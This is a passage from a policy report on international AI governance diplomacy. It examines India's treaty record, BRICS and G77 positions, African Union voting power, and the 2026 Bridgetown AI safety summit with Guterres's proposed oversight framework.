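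India does accept intrusive treaties when they treat everyone alike. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996, the same month that the UN General Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban. It then declared a stockpile it had not previously acknowledged, and destroyed it under international inspection by 2009. The convention requires every member to give up chemical weapons and open its plants to inspectors, so India probably objects less to inspection than to unequal rules. It might accept a duty to test AI models above some level of capability if the duty applied in every country. A treaty that let the present leaders keep frontier models and barred others from building them would remind Indian diplomats of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

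### The institutions India built

India's best qualification for writing a treaty on access to AI is the International Solar Alliance. Modi and François Hollande, then the French president, launched it at the Paris climate conference in 2015. Its founding treaty entered into force in December 2017, and more than a hundred countries have joined. Its headquarters is in Gurugram, outside Delhi.

The treaty is short and requires little of its members, who don't have to supply each other with solar panels. They can join voluntary programmes to combine their orders for solar equipment, share research and train technicians. The combined orders are meant to help small countries get better prices than any of them could get alone. The money comes mainly from voluntary contributions, and India provided $27 million to start the organisation.

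In an AI version of the solar alliance, thirty governments with small budgets could buy computing time together and negotiate a discount. India has some relevant experience, since its national AI programme already rents more than 38,000 processors to startups and researchers at subsidised rates. But such a body could not force companies to sell to its members or the United States to allow chip exports. Light duties also do not guarantee that large powers will stay. The United States joined the solar alliance in 2021 and announced in January 2026 that it would leave the alliance and dozens of other international bodies.

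India has used the same approach elsewhere. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers recognised two more of its projects, a coalition for disaster-resilient infrastructure and an alliance to conserve big cats, according to the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). Both offer expertise and cooperation to willing countries, and neither requires rich countries to give up anything valuable.

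When India did ask rich countries to give something up, it got a small part of what it wanted. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the World Trade Organization suspend patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property rights on products needed against Covid-19, so that manufacturers anywhere could make them. More than sixty governments co-sponsored the proposal. The EU, Britain and Switzerland resisted it, and the United States came to support a waiver only for vaccines. In June 2022 ministers adopted a decision that eased the patent rules for vaccines in developing countries for five years. It did not cover tests or treatments, or require companies to explain how they made their vaccines.

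This is the closest precedent for an Indian push on access to AI, and its results were mixed. India found a partner in Africa, proposed a text early in the crisis, attracted a large coalition and won partial support from the United States. But the negotiations took twenty months, by which time the worst vaccine shortage had passed. Know-how was the hardest thing to obtain, and building advanced AI models requires a great deal of it.

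India has also drafted a global treaty, a comprehensive convention against terrorism that it proposed at the UN in 1996. Thirty years later, governments still disagree about whether the text should cover armed struggles for national liberation and the actions of state forces. In May 2026, BRICS ministers, chaired by India, again called for the convention's "expeditious finalization and adoption". India showed patience and legal skill in the talks, but these were not enough to settle a political dispute about whom the definition of terrorism would cover. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty would face a similar dispute as soon as they tried to define which models it covers.

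The cases suggest that India likes institutions that widen access and dislikes treaties that fix an unequal status in law. It also protects its sovereignty and its armed forces, as the vote on autonomous weapons shows better than any nuclear case. A treaty that widened access to AI and set up an AI body in India would suit these preferences very well. India might accept limits on frontier models in exchange for such a treaty, but little in its record suggests that it would propose them.

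### Could India write the text?

India's diplomats have recent experience in getting countries to agree on wording. During India's G20 presidency in 2023, they got Russia and the Western members to accept a single declaration despite the war in Ukraine, after days of negotiation over the draft. The African Union became a permanent member of the G20 at the same summit. The leaders also agreed on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI that takes its risks into account. A treaty's preamble could use the same wording because it commits countries to little.

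India can also run a large programme of meetings. As BRICS chair in 2026, it held more than four hundred in thirty cities, according to *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (El Ciudadano, 2026). Its foreign service has roughly a thousand officers in the senior cadre, which is small for a country of its size but many more than most developing countries could spare. At least one former Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, knows the subject well. He chaired the UN discussions on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018 and became the Secretary-General's technology envoy in 2022, though as a UN official he does not take instructions from Delhi.

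Technical expertise is more of a constraint. India has a very large number of software engineers, and the government is paying startups to build models that handle its 22 official languages on small computing budgets, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). This work is good preparation for drafting provisions on access, local data and affordable systems. In January 2025, India also announced an AI Safety Institute, organised as a network of universities and other partners. But no Indian company develops frontier models, so few people in India have tested one before release, and Indian drafters would have to rely on people abroad for that experience.

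Much of the money in Indian AI also comes from abroad. Google has committed $15 billion over five years to an AI hub, Microsoft $17.5 billion over four years to cloud and AI infrastructure, and Amazon $35 billion by 2030 to all its business in India. The Indian government's fund for startups in AI and other advanced technology is $1.1 billion. OpenAI has arranged to use data centres belonging to the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services.

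This investment gives the government a reason to avoid rules that the companies dislike. It also puts their offices, data centres and a huge number of their customers under Indian law, which gives India some leverage that a smaller country lacks. Delhi could, for instance, make the terms it offers data centres depend on whether they provide computing time to poorer neighbours. It hasn't tried this, so nobody knows how the companies would respond.

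### What BRICS agreed under India

BRICS began as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since added Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Chairing BRICS gave India a chance to win support for an AI treaty from China and influential countries in the Group of 77, but India doesn't seem to have used that chance.

BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI in July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship. In the text on the BRICS website, they wrote that global governance of AI should "address the needs of all countries, especially those of the Global South", and that it must operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter and respect sovereignty. A treaty can respect sovereignty, since states choose whether to join, but a delegate could still quote that passage with some effect against outside inspection of AI developers.

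The BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026 but could not agree on a joint statement because of the war involving Iran, so India issued a chair's statement instead. The ministers did not disagree about AI, and NDTV (2026) reported that they welcomed the February summit and committed to carrying out the 2025 statement. They also stressed international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026).

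In a passage on manufacturing, the ministers supported technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". Diplomats from poorer countries usually want stronger wording, such as "concessional", because mutually agreed terms let the owner of a technology refuse. China owns a good deal of technology, and India hopes to. A treaty on access to AI would also need wording on transfer, and BRICS has already accepted the weaker version for manufacturing.

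By the BRICS summit in September, India had got Iran and the United Arab Emirates to agree on one text, and the leaders adopted it by consensus. They recognised that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). Press accounts mention no call for an AI treaty. Confusingly, this text is also called the New Delhi Declaration, and IANS attributes to it a passage on access to AI resources that closely follows the wording of February's AI summit.

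Modi went further than the text when he told the other leaders that the Global South should stop being a "rule follower" and become a "rule shaper". He asked for equal participation in setting international rules for AI, cyberspace, outer space and biotechnology. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that he proposed that BRICS finish a ten-point roadmap on reforming global governance, including rule-making, before its next summit. India could add a proposal for AI treaty talks, but China takes the chair in 2027 and will have a large say in what happens to the roadmap.

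### Go-between or American partner?

India belongs to groups that otherwise have little to do with each other. It is in BRICS with China and Russia, and in February it joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance. Jahangir and Hendrix note that in September 2026 India joined the EU, Canada, Kenya, Brazil and Barbados in signing a declaration in support of multilateralism and UN reform. Two months later it voted for Russia's draft resolution on AI, over American objections.

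On the favourable view, these ties make India the natural go-between. It can find out privately what Washington would accept, take that to Beijing or Brasília, and come back with an answer. Its diplomats did something similar in the G20 in 2023, with help from Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. India also has more to offer each side than a neutral country such as Switzerland, because American companies want its market and other developing countries want to copy its public digital systems for identity and payments.

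The opposing case is that India has already taken a side on the part of AI that matters most by joining Pax Silica, which exists to secure chips, minerals and computing infrastructure for its members. A government that cannot get chips may not want its treaty written by one that has just secured better access to them. The business-friendly declaration that India issued with the United States in February adds to the impression that it has taken a side. If India later proposed weak wording on access, other members of the Group of 77 might suspect that it had cleared the wording with Washington first.

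There is little direct evidence that India has lost their trust. No government in the group appears to have publicly complained about Pax Silica, and the low number of African endorsements for the February declaration has several possible explanations. India's vote for the Russian draft is also evidence that it doesn't simply follow the United States. The suspicion that it does would probably do more harm if India wrote a treaty alone than if it shared the drafting with an African state, as it did over vaccines.

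China is a rival for the same role and started earlier on AI at the UN. It tabled the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The two countries fought a deadly border clash in 2020, and though relations have improved since, China has no obvious reason to help India speak for developing countries on AI. It can influence the Group of 77 directly, since the group negotiates as "the Group of 77 and China". In the BRICS ministers' statement, China and Russia support a greater role for India in the UN, but that is vaguer than support for an Indian draft.

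Pakistan might be a more stubborn opponent. Jaishankar described an unnamed neighbour as the epicentre of global terrorism in his 2025 General Assembly speech (Jayaraman, 2025, *At UNGA, India Calls for Global Action Against Terrorism*), and the two governments rarely let each other's UN initiatives pass without comment. They are closer on AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", a position an Indian delegate could also have taken.

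Agreement on substance may not help much if the talks run by consensus. Since 2009 Pakistan has held up negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, because it believes a ban on new production alone would lock in India's advantage. Pakistan could also hold up an Indian draft on AI, particularly if the draft placed a new international body and its computing power in India.

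## What do the Group of 77 and the African Union ask for, and can they negotiate as one?

Pakistan would find it harder to oppose a draft from the whole Group of 77 (G77) than one from India, because Pakistan belongs to the group and would have helped write the text. A draft that every member supported would win a simple majority in the General Assembly even if every other state voted against it. The African Union could supply 54 of those votes, since every African member of the UN is in the G77.

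The Group of 77 and the African Union both want money, computing power, skills and a say in the rules. Neither appears to have asked for a general AI treaty. They could probably negotiate as one on access and capacity, where their members disagree about little except who should pay and who should share technology. They would find it much harder to agree on limits for frontier AI, because in September 2026 several of their leaders publicly disagreed about whether AI needs restraint.

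### What the G77 wants

The G77 states its position mostly in speeches by its chair at UN meetings. Iraq, the chair in 2025, delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025. In it, the group asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes", along with affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. Uruguay took over as chair in 2026 and gave several more speeches under the same title.

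The most complete is the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* of July 2026, which Uruguay delivered at the first Dialogue in Geneva. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and named four priorities:

- Capacity-building should become a permanent part of international cooperation. Instead of isolated training courses, the group wants lasting support for universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations.
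- Governments should put into practice the "innovative voluntary financing options" that the Secretary-General has proposed.
- The Dialogue should lead to projects, by matching countries with partners and with experts from across the UN.
- The Scientific Panel, the Dialogue and the UN's agencies should work together, so that evidence informs policy and policy leads to practical help.

Governments could do all of this without a treaty. They would need willing donors and some reorganisation at the UN.

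Uruguay had made more specific demands two months earlier, in the G77's statement to a preparatory session in New York in May 2026. The group asked for better access to data, computing resources and foundational models, the large general-purpose systems that others can adapt, and wanted this access to be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". In a treaty, "non-discriminatory" would be the most demanding requirement, because a supplier would have to offer every country the same terms. American export controls on advanced chips set different terms for different countries.

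The group also asked for technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms". That is stronger than the "mutually agreed terms" that BRICS foreign ministers accepted for manufacturing in the same month. Eight BRICS countries are also in the G77, and they could accept either phrase in a non-binding document. In treaty talks they would have to choose, and those that own valuable technology would probably prefer the weaker phrase.

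The G77 is less clear about who should transfer the technology. In its January 2026 statement, the group wanted it to come "in particular from developed to developing countries". China counts as a developing country at the UN, so a duty written that way would fall on the United States, Europe and Japan but not on China, which has the second-largest AI industry. In May the group similarly described the countries and corporations that control AI as "mainly from the North". Campaigners from the Global South in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance instead blame "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" in their *Joint statement* (2026). They say these companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

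The G77's statements on funding are not entirely consistent. In May it wanted "adequate, predictable and accessible" financial resources, but the mechanism it supported in July is voluntary, and voluntary contributions are rarely predictable. The word "voluntary" comes from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement in which governments asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing. The G77 may be asking only for what states have already agreed to discuss, and even that has been difficult. Its April 2026 statement complained that the co-chairs' plan for the Dialogue left out the proposed Global Fund on AI.

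The group also objects to sanctions and restrictions on technology. In April it wanted the Dialogue to discuss "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions that a state imposes on its own authority. In May it warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but asked only that governments examine them carefully. American chip controls are the obvious target, and China has the most to gain from their removal.

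### Does the group want binding rules?

The G77 came closest to asking for a treaty in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel. In its statement, the group said it had consistently underscored "the urgent need for comprehensive international frameworks" that fully include developing countries. A framework can be a binding convention or a set of principles. The group did not specify which it meant, or ask for a negotiating committee.

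In May the G77 added that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". The sentence comes in a passage about biased algorithms, a lack of transparency, surveillance and manipulation, and the next one calls for safeguards against discrimination and exclusion. The G77 seems to have had these problems in mind, rather than the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, to which EU law applies the term "systemic risk". Supporters of frontier limits could still make good use of the sentence, particularly because of the shared term. But the G77's objections to relying on companies' promises, though real, don't amount to support for capability limits or for tests before release.

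By July the group's tone was more cautious. It accepted that transparency, accountability and human oversight were essential, but said that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries could apply them. This could become a useful treaty clause under which poorer countries would take on duties as they received help. The group also insisted on respect for sovereignty and "policy space", meaning each government's freedom to choose its own rules.

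The G77 has supported binding international agreements on other issues. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2025), its foreign ministers welcomed the General Assembly's decision to conclude a binding agreement on protecting people in disasters. They also called for an "ambitious international legally binding instrument" on plastic pollution, with financial and technical help for countries that would struggle to implement it. For the high-seas treaty, they wanted mandatory as well as voluntary funding, and a secretariat in a developing country. The G77 could include all of these demands in a draft on AI, but so far it has made none of them about AI.

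There are several possible reasons for this. In July the group said that the UN had "built the architecture" and now had to use it, so it may not want to start another negotiation before the Panel and the Dialogue have produced anything. Its members may also worry that a treaty would restrict their own AI industries. Finally, a common position tends to leave out whatever divides the members, and a treaty would divide them more than a training programme would.

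The G77's foreign ministers met again in New York on 25 September 2026, three days after Türkiye's president called for an AI convention. Their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) praised the group's role in strengthening developing countries' "joint negotiating capacity" at the UN. Türkiye is not a member of the group, and the G77 does not appear to have taken up Türkiye's proposal or tabled its own draft resolution on AI governance that autumn. In a debate on UN communications, the G77 warned that people could misuse AI to spread disinformation.

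The South Centre, a Geneva research organisation that belongs to developing-country governments, has gone further, with seven proposals in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Four would fit easily into the G77's position: the Global Fund on AI, more partnerships between developing countries, support for open-source AI, and a real role for poorer countries in setting standards and designing safety evaluations. A fifth is for rules that are compatible across borders but not uniform, which leaves each country free to regulate in its own way.

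The two remaining proposals are more ambitious. One is that technology transfer and knowledge sharing should be "mandated", a word the G77 has avoided. The other would treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, so that a developing country could control how others mine its national data and take a share of the gains. G77 ministers already support a similar principle for plants and microbes, including the genetic data that companies derive from them. The principle would be harder to apply to AI, because a language model learns from billions of web pages and nobody has a good way to decide how much of its value came from any one country. Some governments might also use control over "national data" to control what their own citizens publish.

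Campaigners want AI agreements to follow the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from environmental treaties. Under this principle, all states share a duty, but richer states must do more. The G77 firmly defends the principle in climate talks but did not include it in the AI position that Uruguay presented in Geneva. Including it would soon raise the question of whether China belongs with the richer states.

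### How more than 130 governments agree

The G77 has practically no voting rules. The country in the chair drafts a position and circulates it, diplomats from the other members propose changes, and the chair delivers the text once nobody objects. A small secretariat in New York helps, but the chair's own diplomats do much of the work. The chair rotates each year between Africa, Asia and Latin America. If the usual rotation continues, an African state will follow Uruguay in 2027 and hold the post that autumn, the next normal opportunity to propose a mandate for treaty talks.

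China is not formally a member of the Group of 77, but it contributes money and has joined the group's common positions since the 1990s, so the group issues them in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". In practice, the chair is unlikely to deliver a text that China opposes. The group gains the support of a permanent member of the Security Council with a large AI industry, and in return it avoids saying anything awkward about that industry in its texts.

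The group also drafts resolutions. It tables many of the development texts in the Assembly's Second Committee. In the G77's statement to the Committee on Information (2026), it called itself the "penholder" for both of that committee's resolutions. The committee adopted them in May 2026 as a "technical rollover", carrying over the previous text with minimal changes. A new AI treaty would take far more work, with several years of bargaining over wording that had no earlier version.

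A common position doesn't oblige members to vote together. In February the Group of 77 supported the Secretary-General's choice of experts for the Scientific Panel and regretted that anyone had called a vote. But Paraguay, a member, voted against the appointments. Only 117 countries voted in favour, so at least a dozen other members must have abstained or stayed away. The vote on the Russian AI draft in November was even more divided.

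G77 members also belong to other groups. At a meeting with the Panel's co-chairs in June, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with statements from both the G77 and the League of Arab States, then added some points of its own. Aligning with several groups does little harm in a debate, but in treaty talks it can mean that a country supports the G77's wording and then a competing proposal from its region.

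A treaty that included frontier AI would also take the G77 outside its usual subjects. The group speaks mainly on economic, social and budgetary matters, and most of its members work through the Non-Aligned Movement on disarmament and security. A chapter on access to computing power would clearly fall within the G77's remit, but the group would have to decide whether to develop a position on models that could help somebody build a biological weapon or leave that chapter to others.

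### What the African Union can do with 54 votes

The African Union's main document on AI is its Continental AI Strategy, which ministers approved in Accra in July 2024. Its five broad aims are to gain the benefits of AI, build African capabilities, reduce the risks, attract investment and cooperate across borders. Its approach is close to the G77's. Governments are supposed to write national strategies and laws to suit their own conditions, but the strategy does not bind them.

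African states have made stronger demands about weapons. The African Group called for binding rules at the 2018 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and West African governments repeated the call in Freetown in 2024. The AU's fifteen-member Peace and Security Council began to discuss AI in June 2024 and has asked for a common African position on how AI affects peace and security. African governments are therefore willing to restrict some uses of AI by treaty, but they have not, as a group, asked for treaty limits on the general-purpose models that companies sell.

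The African Union can also write legal text about technology. Early in 2024 it adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, including when a hacking operation violates a state's sovereignty. Few regional organisations have produced anything comparable. The common position gives African diplomats agreed language to start from, and shows that 55 governments with very different political systems can settle a technical legal question when they have a good draft.

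The AU's seat in the G20 will matter in 2027, when Britain will seek agreement there on a single set of AI principles. An African representative can object to wording that ignores access before it reaches the UN with the largest economies' backing. But the AU changes its chair every year.

African states have the most influence in the General Assembly, where abstentions do not count towards the result. In November, 136 states voted yes or no on the Russian AI draft. With the same turnout, a united African Group could supply 54 of the 69 votes needed for a simple majority. If the Assembly required two thirds, the group could defeat the proposal by itself. If all 193 members voted, African states would need 43 allies to pass a text by simple majority and 11 to block one that required two thirds.

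However, African governments do not always vote together on AI, and they split on the Russian draft. They united on the tax convention after years of work, supported by experts from their tax authorities, on a problem that costs their treasuries money. AI is a newer subject, and they have had less time to work out what they want from a treaty on it.

A bloc with many votes still needs staff to negotiate a treaty. The AU Commission, the union's secretariat in Addis Ababa, relies on foreign donors for much of its programme budget. It can prepare papers and coordinate, but it cannot commit members to a treaty. At the UN in New York, the chair of the African Group changes every month, so in talks lasting several years, one country would have to be willing to lead on the subject throughout. That country would also have to find technical experts it could spare for the sessions.

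The G77 has the same problem. In April it asked the co-chairs of the Dialogue not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are small. It also asked about progress on the travel support for developing countries that the Assembly's August 2025 resolution had provided for. In November 2026, Zambia was still complaining that funding had not been secured. If the UN cannot reliably pay for delegates to attend a two-day meeting, it will struggle to fund their travel to a negotiation with several sessions a year.

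Ratification takes longer still. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, opened for signature in 1996 and took effect in 2009. African governments broadly agreed with it from the start, but many parliaments and ministries had more urgent work.

### What leaders said in September 2026

Leaders exposed the divisions within both blocs during the Assembly's opening debate and a Security Council meeting on AI in the same week. Kashim Shettima, Nigeria's vice president, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war but stressed what it could do for health, education, farming and productivity, Jahangir and Hendrix report. Nigeria has reason to be hopeful, because the International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the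 right conditions, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

Nigeria's position matters more than most because it led for Africa on the tax convention and might lead for it again. Shettima did not reject all rules, and his government had endorsed India's shared library of testing tools in February. But a Nigerian-led African draft would probably begin with what AI can do for development, and someone else would have to supply a chapter on catastrophic risk.

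Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was open to slowing frontier AI as long as this did not become "gatekeeping". He also supported a China-led initiative for cooperation on AI, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that Pakistan returned to the Security Council in November to ask for guardrails against an AI arms race and strict human control over nuclear decisions. Of the governments that spoke about slowing AI, Pakistan came closest to the bargain a combined treaty would need, in which developing countries accept limits in return for access.

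Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to giving governments control over innovation, which he argued would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents. Argentina is a founding member of the G77, which five months earlier had asked the Dialogue to discuss the accountability of the private sector and technology platforms. It is hard to see how one text could satisfy both positions.

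Several African and Asian leaders cared more about who writes the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or just receive standards written by others, Dunya News reported. The country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported the proposed capacity-building fund in the main debate. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. These are the G77's usual demands, and nothing in Nigeria's or Pakistan's speeches contradicts them.

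The leaders' positions could soften once negotiators offer money, since none of them was responding to a draft treaty and speeches to the General Assembly are partly for the audience at home. Argentina's opposition looks the most durable because it rests on a general objection to regulation, which a better offer on chips would not remove.

### Can minerals buy influence?

Suminwa and Lamola both connected AI to critical minerals, which manufacturers need for electronics and batteries. Suminwa mentioned cobalt, and Lamola called for more beneficiation, which means processing minerals in Africa before exporting them. Neither threatened to withhold supplies, but the connection they drew suggests a possible trade in which Africa provides materials for the AI industry and receives computing power, technology or a larger role in governance.

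The Democratic Republic of Congo has already used this kind of power, though not over AI. It mines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt. In February 2025 it suspended exports to raise the price, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. The price rose sharply, which shows that a poor country with a dominant share of a mineral can move a world market alone.

AI is a less suitable target. Most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, and Chinese companies refine most of it, so a shortage would hurt China's battery industry long before it stopped AI training. South Africa is slightly more directly connected to AI because it mines most of the world's platinum and ruthenium, which manufacturers use in hard disks. But the hardest things to replace in AI are advanced chips and the machines that make them, and no African country controls the supply of either.

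When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, it had strong leverage over the United States because it refined most of the world's supply as well as mining much of it. China's example supports Lamola's case for processing minerals in Africa, but refineries take years to build and need a lot of electricity to run.

Mineral producers would also have to act together, and they have good reasons to make separate deals instead. In December 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo signed a partnership with the United States that offers American companies favoured access to mining projects, as part of a wider effort to end the war in its east. A government fighting a war will probably value security help over a treaty clause on computing time. Each such deal leaves the bloc with less to bargain with.

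The G77 has not adopted minerals as leverage. In April it raised them only as an environmental matter, noting that many of those used for AI come from the Global South. Its ministers defend each state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, which would give exporters a legal argument for restricting mineral exports. Making that argument would be awkward for a group that complains about restrictions on technology. Minerals could still provide leverage on a smaller scale, for instance if a producer required companies buying its ore to help pay for a regional data centre.

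### Which demands could survive a negotiation?

| Demand | Members that might resist | Prospects as a joint demand |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent capacity-building | none so far | strong |
| An equal say in rules made at the UN | Argentina | strong |
| A fund with voluntary contributions | none so far | strong |
| Compulsory contributions to a fund | richer members and China, if they had to pay | uncertain |
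| Fewer restrictions on chips and models | members close to the United States | fairly strong |
| Compulsory technology transfer | China, India and other owners of technology | weak |
| Binding duties on AI companies | Argentina, perhaps Nigeria | weak without an exchange |
| Limits on frontier AI | Argentina, Nigeria, perhaps India | weak without an exchange |

Capacity-building is the safest demand because every member can gain from it and none has to change its laws. It is also the easiest for the United States and China to grant, since a training centre costs far less than computing power and reveals no commercial secrets. A bloc that put it first might get it quickly and then have little left to bargain for.

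Money would test the group's unity more. Its members include some of the poorest countries in the world as well as Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which could afford to contribute. They all support a voluntary fund because it doesn't require them to contribute. If contributions were compulsory, negotiators would have to decide which countries count as rich. The easiest solution for the group would be to charge only developed countries, but the United States would be unlikely to accept that because it would exempt China.

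The G77 and China would be more united in opposing export restrictions than their differing interests suggest. China wants the most advanced chips, while a small African country mostly wants affordable computing time, which it could rent from a data centre abroad. The United States could exploit this difference by offering the small country computing time while keeping its controls on China. The G77 would then have to decide whether to negotiate for its poorest members or for China, its most powerful partner.

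Pakistan's condition is the best available basis for a common position on limits, because it lets a government support them without accepting permanent dependence. Nigeria might accept it if the limits applied only to a few of the most powerful models and did not restrict ordinary uses in hospitals and on farms, but Argentina probably would not. Because the Group of 77 works by consensus, Argentina's refusal could keep limits out of the common position, but it could not prevent the African Group from proposing them under its own name.

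## What have Barbados and other smaller developing states proposed?

Barbados, an island state of about 280,000 people, has gone further than the Group of 77 or the African Union in asking for safety and access together. On 23 November 2026, it hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN. At the summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that AI developers should pay for harm their systems cause, and that a government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency.

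Barbados does not appear to have turned these ideas into a draft resolution or a treaty text. Its work on climate finance shows that a small state can get much larger institutions to adopt its ideas, though mainly ideas that cost those institutions little.

### The Bridgetown summit

The one-day summit took place partly online. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, the heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. The organisers kept military uses of AI off the agenda and devoted one discussion to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. They did not plan to negotiate a text.

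The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Call has no legal force, and it probably didn't go through the line-by-line negotiation that gives diplomatic wording its value. Xinhua's Chinese-language report puts attendance at more than 250 people, but press accounts don't name any governments that endorsed the Call, so it is unclear how many states support it.

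Mottley linked the main request, more money for capacity, to the summit's focus on safety. She argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people from them. Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

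Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, took a somewhat different message from the summit. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), she said it had heeded her country's joint appeal with Norway for control of frontier models. Mottley also reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, probably the Finnish-Norwegian one. Governments seeking data centres and those seeking limits on frontier models could both leave satisfied, because neither had to agree to anything the other wanted.

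### Guterres's framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the summit to call for a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight. He wanted governments to develop it within the next year, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). When he spoke to reporters at the close, he asked them to begin discussions on it, as allAfrica (2026) reports, and listed six elements:

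- safety measures that countries share
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put the rest into practice

The support in the last item makes the list easier for developing countries to accept. In July the G77 had said that principles of good governance must come with concrete support, and Guterres put that support in the same framework as the oversight of advanced models. He has separately proposed a fund for capacity-building. It is still undecided who would pay for the support or the fund.

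"It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said of the framework, which he described as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. It may resemble the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies and public bodies that an American standards agency published in 2023. If governments meet the November 2027 deadline, they will have agreed on guidance, but treaty talks would still need a mandate. The guidance could make those talks easier, because a country that already tests models by a common method has less reason to fear being required to use it.

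Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, nearly eleven months before his deadline. He said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to keep control of its world. But the Security Council had not chosen a successor after ten straw polls, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth poll. Eleven of the fifteen members encouraged her candidacy, but two members with a veto opposed it. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight supporters and one opponent with a veto, and candidates from Guyana and Argentina were also running.

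All four come from G77 countries, though that is weak evidence of what any of them would do on AI. Grynspan has led the UN's trade and development agency, which warned in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were absent from the main discussions on AI governance. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile who has also been a candidate, treats AI mainly as a problem of governance and institutions, according to Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*.

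*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that the next Secretary-General will inherit several projects Guterres announced in July, including the Global Fund for AI and a capacity-building network. A Secretary-General can promote these projects or let them fade. But only governments can introduce a resolution, so the framework needs a government to sponsor it, and Barbados is an obvious candidate.

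### Processors, tests, damages and a kill switch

Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would set up the pools together to give every country a basic level of computing power. A university in Saint Lucia, for instance, could apply for hours on machines elsewhere in the Caribbean instead of buying its own.

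The pools would mainly widen access to computing. They would also help safety a little, because researchers need processors to run and test open-weight models. A pool that offered only basic computing would be far too small to train a frontier model.

It is less clear whether they are the best use of scarce money. Electricity is expensive on most Caribbean islands and hurricanes are frequent, so renting computing time abroad might be cheaper. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies but can still help their businesses use the technology. Sebastian Bastian, the innovation minister of the Bahamas, has warned that access will mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Somebody would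 also have to decide how to allocate the computing time. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union has called for a regional framework on AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026), and such a framework could include rules for a shared pool.

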